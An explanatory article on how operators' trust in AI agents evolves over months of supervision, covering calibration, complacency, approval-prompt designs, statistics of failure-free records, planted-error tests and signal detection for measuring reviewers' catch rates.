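# How operators' trust in AI agents changes over months of use, and how to keep it matched to reliability

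## What does it mean for an operator's trust in an AI agent to be calibrated?

An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or changing records. Its operator is the person who assigns the work, supervises it and is responsible for the result. Operators rarely have time to check everything an agent does, so they have to decide how far to trust it, based mainly on its record so far. Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s in people who supervise autopilots, factory controllers and alarms, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

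Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of configuration changes on its servers, such as how much memory a program gets, which machines may connect to which, and when a security certificate renews. In week one, the agent asks an engineer for permission before each change, using an *approval prompt*. She reads every prompt, looks up the settings she doesn't recognise, tries doubtful changes on a test machine, and stops a few bad ones. By month six, the agent has made thousands of changes and she approves most prompts within a couple of seconds. She last stopped a change eleven weeks ago. She may have learned that the agent is good, or she may have stopped looking, and it is hard for anyone watching her to tell which.

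*Vigilance* is the sustained readiness to notice rare events, and she has had few such events to notice. If she now checks less than the agent's failure rate and the stakes warrant, that is *complacency*. Two seconds may be enough to check a change to a test machine but far too little for a change to the payment database. *Automation bias* means following a system's advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, the agent attributes an outage to low memory and recommends a restart, and she restarts the server without opening the log that shows a full disk. She may also have some *skill decay*, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, and not notice it until the agent is down and she has to write a routing rule by hand.

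Her employer would most like to know her *catch rate*, the share of the agent's errors that she notices and stops. If the agent got 20 changes wrong last month and she stopped 5, her catch rate was 25 percent. But probably nobody at the company knows the agent made 20 errors, because a missed error tends to stay hidden until something breaks. One way around this is a *planted error*. Her team puts a known mistake into her queue, such as a rule that would open a customer database to the internet, makes sure it cannot take effect, and sees whether she approves it.

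### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Trust* is the operator's expectation that the agent will do a task properly when she cannot be sure it will. *Reliance* is what she does based on that expectation, such as letting the agent act, accepting its output, or skipping a check. *Reliability* is how often the agent performs a given kind of task correctly under given conditions.

The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to a 2004 review by Lee and See. *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape the operator's trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on can all affect this process.

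In the server example, reliability, trust and reliance can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose that on Tuesday the vendor replaces the agent's language model with one that is worse at firewall rules, which decide what traffic may reach a server. Reliability has dropped, but the engineer's trust in the agent and her reliance on it stay the same. On Friday she has sixty prompts waiting and a train to catch, so she approves them unread. She trusts the agent as much as she did that morning, and only her reliance has changed. A week later a friend at another firm tells her that the same agent took down a database there. Her trust falls, but she still has the same deadline and keeps approving prompts at the usual pace.

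Experiments show the same separation, though mostly with simple decision aids and in single sessions. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) analysed 80 online participants who judged whether an image held more blue or more orange squares, saw an automated recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent for half of the participants and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the rest. Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and the ratings did not change detectably in either group. How often they switched to the aid's answer shifted slightly with its accuracy. The two groups' trends differed significantly from each other, but neither was significant alone.

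In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that manipulated reliability and found the opposite imbalance. Better automation raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence, and the correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low. The link was also weak among experts. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment with dermatologists, trust explained 5.8 percent of the variance in how strongly they relied on the AI's advice. A company that surveys its operators about their trust in an agent therefore learns rather little about whether they read the prompts.

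### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Calibrated trust* matches a system's reliability, rising and falling with it across tasks and over time. *Overtrust* is trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, and *undertrust* is trusting it less. Lee and See describe the match using three properties, and an operator can do well on one while doing badly on the others.

They use "calibration" in a narrow sense, for the correspondence between how much a person trusts the automation and what it can do. If the engineer expects 98 changes in 100 to be right and 98 are right, her trust is calibrated. If only 90 are right, she overtrusts the agent by eight points. Nothing in this requires trust to be moderate. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, who worked out a guideline for reading the scores of a trust questionnaire, regard "I trust it completely"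 as a sign of possible overtrust and prefer answers in a moderate-to-high range. That seems a reasonable trigger for a second look, but no fixed range can amount to calibration, because the right level depends on the system. (How much trust a given run of successes justifies is a statistical question of its own.)

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the company runs three agents that get 70, 90 and 98 percent of their changes right, and the engineer expects 84, 86 and 88 percent. Her average expectation of 86 percent is correct, but her trust varies by only 4 points across agents whose reliability varies by 28, so she will treat the worst agent almost like the best.

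*Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Lee and See call the first kind functional specificity. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, of which 900 are routine and 100 are firewall rules, and that 9 of the routine changes and 11 of the firewall rules are wrong. The agent is right 98 percent of the time overall, but more than half of its errors are in the firewall rules, which are a tenth of its work. An engineer who expects every kind of change to be right 98 percent of the time is correct about the total, but that expectation doesn't help them decide which prompts to read.

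Temporal specificity, the corresponding property over time, describes whether trust follows changes in capability as they happen or only long-run shifts. Lee and See relate it to a time constant. In the time-series analysis they describe, a fault affects trust most at first and then less over time, along an exponential curve. If the agent's reliability drops from 98 to 92 percent, and the engineer's expectation closes the gap with a time constant of three weeks, then after three weeks she has closed about 63 percent of it and still expects roughly 94 changes in 100 to be right. This assumes that she sees the failures, but Lee and See point out that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

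### Misuse and disuse

Overtrust and undertrust are attitudes. Researchers describe the behaviours that tend to go with them using two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

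The engineer misuses the agent when she approves firewall rules without reading them, and she disuses it when she insists on renewing certificates by hand even though it renews them without error. Her Friday with the sixty prompts shows that an operator can misuse an agent without overtrusting it, simply because she has a train to catch.

Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and trace them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose the agent attaches a warning to risky-looking changes, and the warning appears on 90 percent of the bad ones and 10 percent of the good ones. If 20 of 1,000 changes are bad, the engineer sees 18 justified warnings and 98 unjustified ones. After a month of this, most people would ignore the warning. Parasuraman and Riley also describe *abuse*, where designers and managers automate a function without due regard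 for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator whatever tasks remain. An example would be a manager who cut the engineer's review time to ten seconds per prompt because the agent had been doing well.

### How people supervise agents now

Current products let an operator approve each action, approve a plan, watch and interrupt, or review finished work. Many people mix these.

In the first week, the engineer approved each of the agent's actions. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which handles server operations, works this way in Review mode. It might propose restarting a slow service, with a note that this may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and an administrator selects Approve or Deny. Only infrastructure operations require this approval, so the agent can send an email without it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a similar Manual mode for the coding agent Claude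 Code, which stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

Claude Code also has a plan mode, which blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Before approving, Anthropic suggests asking what the change could break, which step is riskiest, and which options the agent passed over. A user of GitHub's Copilot agent can watch a running session, including the files it reads and the changes it makes, and type a correction or stop it. When the task is done, Copilot opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that waits for review. If the project requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who requested the work, so someone else has to approve it.

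Approving each action is becoming less common as the default. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the editor VS Code start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Sessions that still show prompts include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode at the same time, so an operator can greatly increase her reliance with one selection. Microsoft advises customers to begin in Review mode, observe the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then let it act alone on the patterns they consistently approve. This advice is sensible if the operator reads the recommendations during those weeks. But consistent approval only shows that she relies on the agent, and an approval rate near 100 percent could come from a reliable agent or from an inattentive operator.

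Calibration is also harder for agents than for the automation that Lee and See had in mind, because agents' tasks are open-ended. Microsoft says that a script runs the same action whatever the context, while its agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. The agent can run any command that its permissions allow, apart from some blocked operations such as deletions. An autopilot's reliability can be stated for each of its few modes, but before anyone can state an agent's reliability, they have to decide which tasks count as the same kind.

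The system also keeps changing. Anthropic updated Claude Code from version 2.1.143 to 2.1.149 in the week of May 18–22, 2026. Most such releases probably don't change the underlying model, but an operator's six-month record still covers a series of somewhat different systems.

Output also takes effort to check. A firewall rule can be valid and look tidy but still expose a database, and finding that out may take longer than writing the rule. Some of the evidence comes from the agent, since Microsoft's agent checks whether its own fix worked and reports the result. Approval prompts have one advantage over older control systems. Lee and See note that people can observe a machine that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, only by relying on it, whereas an agent in Review mode shows what it would do before acting.

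### The case against calibration as an aim

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think that researchers apply calibration far beyond the problems it suits. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool deserved trust about distance, but we can infer very little from that about whether the decision was good.

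The example draws on a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, the possible states and their consequences can be listed, even if some of the probabilities are unknown. In a *large-world* problem, the goals, options or states are partly unknown. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration only makes sense in small worlds, because it presupposes that someone can say whether an output was correct, that the standard for correctness doesn't change, and that the framing of the decision is fixed. Trusting an AI recommendation is a form of delegation, which is one strategy among several, including following a rule, taking small steps, or relying on a routine. They propose that AI tools help at higher levels: choosing a strategy, working out which goals and alternatives matter, and deciding whether to delegate at all, with the person and the tool working together to make the uncertainties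 explicit.

This objection doesn't apply to much of the engineer's work. Browsers either accept a renewed certificate or they don't, and Benk and Sokol themselves say that calibration is valuable for well-specified problems. But "make the servers cheaper to run" is not well specified. An agent might do it by keeping fewer backups, and an engineer with perfectly calibrated trust in its ability to cut costs would have no warning.

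Benk and Sokol's alternative still requires trust. If an agent helps the engineer list her goals and options, she has to judge whether the list is any good, so she still has to decide how far to rely on the agent. She also still has to answer a prompt with two buttons. So far, the proposal has not been tested in an experiment and has no measure of success. Benk and Sokol concede that judging decisions by their process is difficult, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful.

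A company can reduce the problem by writing down, before the agent starts, what would count as doing the task properly, such as cutting costs by a tenth while keeping every backup intact. Operators can then match their trust to how well the agent meets that standard. But the standard leaves out whatever the company forgot to write down, and Benk and Sokol make much the same complaint about experiments that force large-world problems into a small-world form. Their point about the standard staying fixed is harder to answer, because after six months of reading the agent's configurations, the engineer's idea of a good configuration may have come partly from the agent.

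## How can one tell whether trust matches reliability?

To tell whether the engineer trusts her agent too much, one needs to know how often the agent is wrong. This error rate is hardest to estimate when the agent has been doing well, because there are few or no failures to count.

### How much a clean record supports

Suppose the agent has made 1,000 changes and nobody has found anything wrong with any of them. Its failure rate might be zero, but an agent that fails occasionally could have produced the same record by luck. If each change fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean changes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the p at which that chance falls to 5 percent, and to treat anything higher as implausible:

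(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is called the *rule of three*. After n tasks without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They give it for series of more than 30 patients.

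The engineer saw 1,000 clean changes in five weeks, but the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At 200 changes a week, that would mean two or three failures a month.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a more central estimate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Someone who starts with no idea how likely success is, and then sees n successes in n trials, should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The paper uses this formula to judge software development methods, but it also works for server changes. After 1,000 changes without a failure, it gives a failure rate of about 0.1 percent.

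Littlewood and Strigini also estimate how long a run without failures will last. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer has no prior belief about it, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After five weeks without a failure, there is an 83 percent chance of a sixth, an even chance of five more, and only about a 9 percent chance of another year. An observer who had good reasons to trust the system beforehand can be more confident, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons. In one of their examples, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, more or less has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

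### Why the record is usually worth less than that

These calculations assume that all failures matter equally, that future work resembles past work, that somebody notices each failure, and that the agent stays the same. None of these assumptions holds for the server agent.

Most of the agent's possible mistakes would do little harm, such as giving a program too much memory. Opening the customer database to the internet could do serious harm, so the company might want that mistake to occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 changes. By the rule of three, it would need to see 300,000 changes without one, which would take almost 29 years at 200 changes a week. Littlewood and Strigini considered a more extreme case. Civil aircraft computers must often have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, and an observer without prior beliefs would have to see a billion failure-free hours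 to expect an even chance of another billion.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first and the remaining ones rarely cause any. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12.

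Averages also hide severe failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models on 12 measures of reliability. They kept safety violations out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1 percent would still have a good average.

Operators also have to split the record by kind of task. Littlewood and Strigini point out that when people speak loosely of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. If 100 of the 1,000 clean changes were firewall rules, the upper bound on the failure probability for firewall rules is 3 percent. If 12 were database migrations, n is too small for the shortcut, and solving the original equation gives 22 percent. This is somewhat pessimistic, since an agent that writes good firewall rules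 probably has some skill at migrations. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) compromises by estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of task, but using data from the other kinds to inform the estimates for those with few observations.

With agents, even two identical requests may not be the same kind of task. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can fail because someone rephrased an instruction or because a database returned its columns in a different order. It can also succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. They run each task several times and score its consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails on the same 1 percent of tasks has the same average success rate as one that fails on a random 1 percent, but the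 engineer can learn which tasks to check only with the first agent.

A clean record only means that nobody found a fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing their outputs. If an agent fails at a rate p and people notice a share d of the failures, they see failures at a rate of p × d. After n changes with no failures noticed, the upper bound on p becomes 3/(n × d). For 1,000 such changes, the bound is 0.6 percent if people notice half the failures and 2.1 percent if they notice 14 percent. An operator who stops looking will therefore produce a cleaner record, and if she and her manager judge the agent by that record, both will mistake her inattention for the agent's reliability.

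Finally, suppose the vendor replaced the agent's model after change 800. Only 200 changes are direct evidence about the current agent, and the bound goes back up to 1.5 percent. Ignoring the other 800 is probably too strict, since successive versions have a lot in common. But Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program, and that the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards. They also knew of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and without one, any decision about how much weight to give the older changes is a guess.

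### When a check pays

Even an exact failure rate would not tell the engineer how much to check. That also depends on what a failure costs, what a check costs, and whether she would notice the failure if she looked. Ignoring the cost of false alarms for now, a check pays when

p × L × d > c

where p is the probability that the change is bad, L is the loss if it goes through, d is her catch rate, and c is the cost of the check.

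If p = 0.001, roughly the central estimate after 1,000 clean changes, and L = $20,000, an unchecked change carries an expected loss of $20. Each check costs c = $5 of her time. If she catches half of the bad changes (d = 0.5), a check saves $10 on average, which is more than it costs. If she catches 14 percent (d = 0.14), a check saves only $2.80 on average, so the company loses $2.20 per check. Checking breaks even at a catch rate of 25 percent.

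By this measure, an engineer who skips these checks is complacent if d = 0.5, but saves the company money if d = 0.14. However, d may be that low because of months of complacency. The company could also improve the check, or keep better backups to reduce L.

The answer is sensitive to p. With the rule-of-three bound of 0.003 instead of 0.001, the check at d = 0.14 is worth $8.40, which is more than it costs. The central estimate is the better choice for a cost that averages out over thousands of changes. Someone who combines an upper bound for p with a worst case for L will order far too many checks, because the two pessimistic assumptions compound. However, a company shouldn't decide by averages if a single loss could ruin it.

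The operator also has to catch an error in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that when an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the operator is being notified and has no control. Her d is then zero, however carefully she reads.

Two systems with nearly the same unaided accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed 39.2 percent human review and the other 29.6 percent. One plausible reason is that some systems' failures are easier to predict, so people can focus their checks on the cases most likely to fail.

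### Asking operators how much they trust the agent

Researchers mostly measure trust, the other half of the comparison, by asking people about it. They most often use a set of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate on a seven-point scale. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as the two ends of one dimension. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. A single dimension fitted the answers poorly, while separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. An engineer could be both confident in the agent's routine work and suspicious of it, but a researcher who reverses the scores for the negative statements and averages all 12 would give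 her a middling trust score.

Twelve items are also a lot to answer every week. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, cut the questionnaire to three items for repeated use and found that the short version still responds to differences in how trustworthy a system is. In their two studies of the full version, 540 people read descriptions of systems such as a self-driving car or a flight-booking app. Statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70 percent of the variance in people's intention to use the system. Trust explained far less of the variance in reliance among the dermatologists described earlier, who took advice from an AI. The settings differ in many ways, but what people say they would do with an imaginary system is presumably much easier to predict than what they do with a real one.

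The Human-Computer Trust Scale, which Beltrão and colleagues used for their guideline, has nine items on a five-point scale. They cover the system's competence, its benevolence, its risks, and the laws and safeguards around it. An average of 2.30 or below counts as undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate, and 3.61 or above as overtrust. These ranges come from 938 survey responses about police facial recognition or biometric payments, with no measurement of how reliable those systems were. Respondents watched a short video and then described their trust in words, and those in the "I trust it completely" group averaged just under 3.7.

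Suppose the engineer gives her agent 5 for competence, 3 for benevolence, 4 for safeguards and 4 for risk, which the scale reverses to 2. Her average is 3.44, or "adequate". The same answers would average 3.44 whether the agent gets 98 percent of its changes right or 70 percent. Beltrão and colleagues tell users to interpret the ranges in context, but this helps only to a limited extent because the score and the failure rate have no unit in common.

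One can ask an operator how many of the agent's next 1,000 firewall rules she expects to be wrong, and an auditor can then compare her answer with the actual count. Her answer will be rough, because people struggle to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 3 in 1,000, but an answer of 1 when the count is 30 suggests that she trusts the agent too much.

The timing of trust ratings also matters. Many studies take one rating at the end. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, collected ratings during use and found that the average area under the curve of those ratings was a better measure of trust over the whole experience. If the engineer rates her trust at 6 out of 7 for eleven weeks and at 3 in the twelfth, after an outage, a final questionnaire records 3, while the average is 5.75. The average describes the three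 months better, but it is less helpful for calibration, because an operator whose trust rose as the agent got worse can have the same average as one whose trust fell. To check calibration, one has to plot the ratings against the agent's reliability over the same weeks.

Under the right conditions, average trust can match reliability closely. In *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017), 21 people inspected drinking glasses with the help of four simulated quality monitors, which were right 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 30 trials per monitor. Over the last five trials, their average trust correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.9996), but a correlation across four averages is little evidence about individuals. The session also took only 45 minutes, and participants saw after each decision whether the glass was really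 faulty. An engineer who approves a bad firewall rule may not get that feedback until months later, if ever.

### Reading the logs

Logs take no extra work to collect and don't depend on operators' self-assessments. The approval rate, the most obvious figure to take from them, is nearly useless for judging whether trust matches reliability.

A reviewer's approval rate is meaningful only once someone has sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless, and by then they can directly calculate the share of harmful prompts the reviewer caught. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 prompts over five weeks, and one is harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of them, and a reviewer who approves everything unread approves 100 percent, a difference of one prompt. A reviewer who stops one harmless prompt and lets the harmful one through also approves 99.9 percent. If 20 of the prompts were harmful,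 an approval rate of 100 percent would be alarming, but one would have to know about the 20 first.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and concludes that people's agreement with the AI shows how much they rely on it, but not whether they rely on it appropriately. To judge that, a researcher has to know whether each piece of advice was correct, and then count the wrong advice people accepted and the right advice they rejected.

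If an engineer starts stopping an agent mid-task more often, the change alone doesn't show why. She may trust the agent less, the agent may be doing worse, or she may be catching problems she used to miss because she has found a better way to follow its work.

Review time is more promising. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent through six programming tasks in a single session. The researchers planted a defect in two of the tasks that passed the automatic checks participants could see. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they dealt with it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which would fit with reading and thinking. But some of the extra minutes must have gone into fixing the defect, so the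 difference in review time was smaller than these averages suggest. Eye movements were not a reliable marker of success, and neither heart nor breathing measures separated caught defects from missed ones.

Very short response times are easier to interpret than long ones. Nobody can evaluate a forty-line firewall change in two seconds, but a prompt that stays open for ten minutes may mean that the operator stepped away.

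Confidence was the least useful signal in that study. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar result for a new display of an agent's work. The display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Dissanayake and colleagues got a more useful signal by asking participants how thoroughly they had checked. Participants rated themselves 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. These ratings tracked time and testing only when the researchers compared each person with their own usual level, so someone who habitually answers 5 has not necessarily checked more than someone who habitually answers 3.

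### Planted errors and signal detection

Planted errors avoid most of these problems because whoever planted them knows the right answer. If the engineer's team slips 50 bad changes into her queue and she stops 35, her catch rate is 70 percent.

On its own, that number can still mislead. She could catch everything by stopping every change. Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which uses two rates. The *hit rate* H is the catch rate under another name. The *false-alarm rate* F is the share of good changes that she stops. Her ability to tell them apart is

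d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. (The symbol d′, or "d prime", has nothing to do with the catch rate d in the checking rule.) Someone who stops good and bad changes equally often has a d′ of zero. A second quantity, the *criterion*, is −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]. It measures how much evidence she wants before she stops a change, and it is higher for people who lean towards approving.

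Suppose that in month one she stops 84 percent of bad changes and 16 percent of good ones, and that by month six her catch rate has fallen to 50 percent. What has happened to her depends on the false alarms:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month one | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Month six, fewer false alarms | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Month six, same false alarms | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

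If her false alarm rate has dropped to 2 percent, she can still tell good changes from bad as well as before, but she has become more willing to approve changes, as one would expect if her trust had grown. If the rate is still 16 percent, she has become worse at telling good changes from bad, probably because of inattention or skill decay. A company would want to respond differently in each case, but the catch rate alone doesn't show which one it faces. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related case for evaluating AI decision aids this way, because two aids can lead to the same overall performance while shifting people's thresholds differently.

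Being readier to approve may also be correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for the best threshold. Leaving out any separate rewards for correct decisions, it is

(odds that the change is good) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The engineer should stop a change when the evidence is at least a certain number of times likelier to come from a bad change than from a good one. That threshold is the ratio of good changes to bad ones, multiplied by the cost of a needless stop divided by the cost of a miss. Suppose a needless stop costs $100 and a miss costs $20,000. When 2 percent of changes are bad, the threshold is 49 × 0.005, or about 0.25, so she should stop a change even if the evidence mildly favours it. When 0.1 percent are bad, the threshold is 999 × 0.005, or about 5. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the best possible policy catches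 96 percent of bad changes and stops 38 percent of good ones in the first situation. In the second, it catches 58 percent of bad changes and stops 4 percent of good ones. So if the agent has improved that much, a large fall in the engineer's catch rate could be what the company should want. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly finds that leaning towards accepting an AI's advice improves people's decisions when the AI is more accurate than they are, and can worsen them when it is less accurate.

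This assumes her ability is fixed, but she could raise her d′ by looking for longer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time and effort the check takes.

#### How many planted errors are enough?

If an operator catches 35 of 50 planted errors, the standard error of her catch rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. The 95 percent margin is about twice that, ±13 points, so her true rate could be from 57 to 83 percent. Narrowing the margin to ±5 points would take more than 300 planted errors.

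If she catches all 50, she may still miss up to 6 percent of errors, again by the rule of three. A perfect score also makes z(H) infinite. The usual correction is to add half a hit and divide by one more than the number of errors, which gives 50.5/51, or 99 percent.

At two a week, among 200 real changes, one engineer needs about half a year to review fifty planted errors, and her catch rate may have changed by then. If it fell from 70 to 50 percent between one batch of 50 and the next, an ordinary significance test would detect the fall only about half the time. A company with ten engineers can pool their results and estimate the team's catch rate within a few weeks, but won't learn much about any one engineer.

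Planting more errors shortens the wait and makes the test less realistic. If 1 real change in 1,000 is bad, two planted errors a week already make bad changes eleven times as common, and an engineer who knows about them may read more carefully than she otherwise would. (Some organisations plant errors for exactly that effect, but it is a nuisance in a measurement.)

The choice of errors matters at least as much as their number. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of participants who resolved the silent defect ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. A company could unintentionally get almost any catch rate, depending on which errors it chose. The safest source is probably the agent's own past mistakes, assigned to months at random so that later batches are no harder than earlier ones.

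The company can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors were missed. In the earlier example, the engineer stopped 5 bad changes in a month. If she catches 25 percent of planted errors, the agent probably made about 20 mistakes, and 15 of them are live on the servers. The estimate is rough because it is based on only five events and assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. But it lets the company count missed errors when judging the agent's reliability, which it cannot do from approval logs or questionnaires.

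### What a study lasting months would need

Researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly to learn how trust changes over months. Comparing new operators with experienced ones is quicker, but the two groups may have differed from the start, and the thoroughness ratings above were informative only when compared within the same person. A workable schedule might be three trust questions and a numerical forecast every month, one or two planted errors every week, and continuous logs of decisions and review times.

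They also need to know which of the agent's real actions were right. Planted errors test the operator but don't measure the agent's own failure rate, so someone other than the operator should audit a random sample of the agent's changes, including those the operator approved. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that people's standards for a correct result were subjective and changed as they worked. Auditors can check whether their own standards have changed by re-grading some of the first month's changes in the sixth month.

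Average trust can change just because some operators leave the study. Suppose 40 operators start with an average trust of 5 out of 7, and the 10 most sceptical, who average 2, stop using the agent by the third month. The average among the remaining 30 is now 6, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers therefore have to report who left, when, and how much they trusted the agent at the time, and compare people only with their own earlier answers. Operators who hand their review duties to a colleague also count as leavers, even if they stay in their jobs.

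Researchers also need to record the agent's version with every measurement, and any changes to its permissions, its instructions or the screen where operators approve its actions. If trust falls, the operators may have grown warier, or the vendor may have shipped a worse model, in which case operators are right to trust the agent less. Giving half the team an update a month later than the rest would let researchers separate the update's effect from the effect of time.

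## How does trust change over months of use?

Nobody seems to have published a months-long study of trust among operators of AI agents. Studies lasting months or years have followed drivers with cruise control, university staff with new invoice software, fighter pilots, and delivery planners. Researchers who study language models have mostly run single sessions, or a handful over a few weeks. Nearly all of them measure trust by asking people about it, so their results are better evidence of what operators expect of a system than of how they use it.

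### Fast growth, then slow growth

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it when the vehicle ahead gets too close, while the driver steers and keeps watch. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, had people use it on real roads ten times over two months. Trust rose along a power function and levelled off after about the fifth drive. On such a curve, trust grows by the same proportion from the first drive to the second as from the fifth to the tenth. According to Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, one reason for this shape is that people's first assessment of a new technology is vague, so each new piece of information can change it a lot.

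Five drives include plenty of ordinary car-following but probably few of the situations the system handles badly. If the engineer's trust in her agent follows the same curve, she may have mostly made up her mind after a week. By then she has seen 200 clean changes, which, by the rule of three, is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.5 percent.

Trust grew less steadily in a study of office software. In August 2020, a large German public university replaced its paper invoices with an electronic system. Researchers surveyed the staff a month before the launch, shortly after they first used the system, and again five and ten months after the launch. Of the 1,176 employees who had to use it, 313 answered at least one survey. Their average trust, measured with three items such as "I completely trust the system", started at 3.85 out of 7 and rose on average by about a third of a point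 per survey. It grew quickly around the launch, barely changed until month five, and then rose again. The university ran extra training between the last two surveys, which may explain the second rise, but the researchers had no untrained group for comparison.

The reasons for trusting the system changed too. Before the launch, people who trusted technology in general also trusted the invoice system more, but this link disappeared once they had used it. Ease of use mattered most just after the launch. Belief in the system's information made no significant difference at first, but it did after five and ten months. This order makes sense, because people can tell within a day whether software is awkward to use, but they need longer to find out whether it gets invoices right. This is a problem for anyone supervising an agent, because an agent that explains itself clearly can gain its operator's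 trust long before she has much evidence about its firewall rules.

The link between trust and reliance also weakened over time. The researchers measured reliance by how far people had stopped copying and printing invoices, which the new system made unnecessary. Shortly after the launch and at five months, people who trusted the system more had cut back further on copying and printing. At ten months the researchers found no significant link, and they suspect that people had got used to the new routine. An engineer who has worked with an agent for a year may likewise skip checks out of habit, however much trust she reports.

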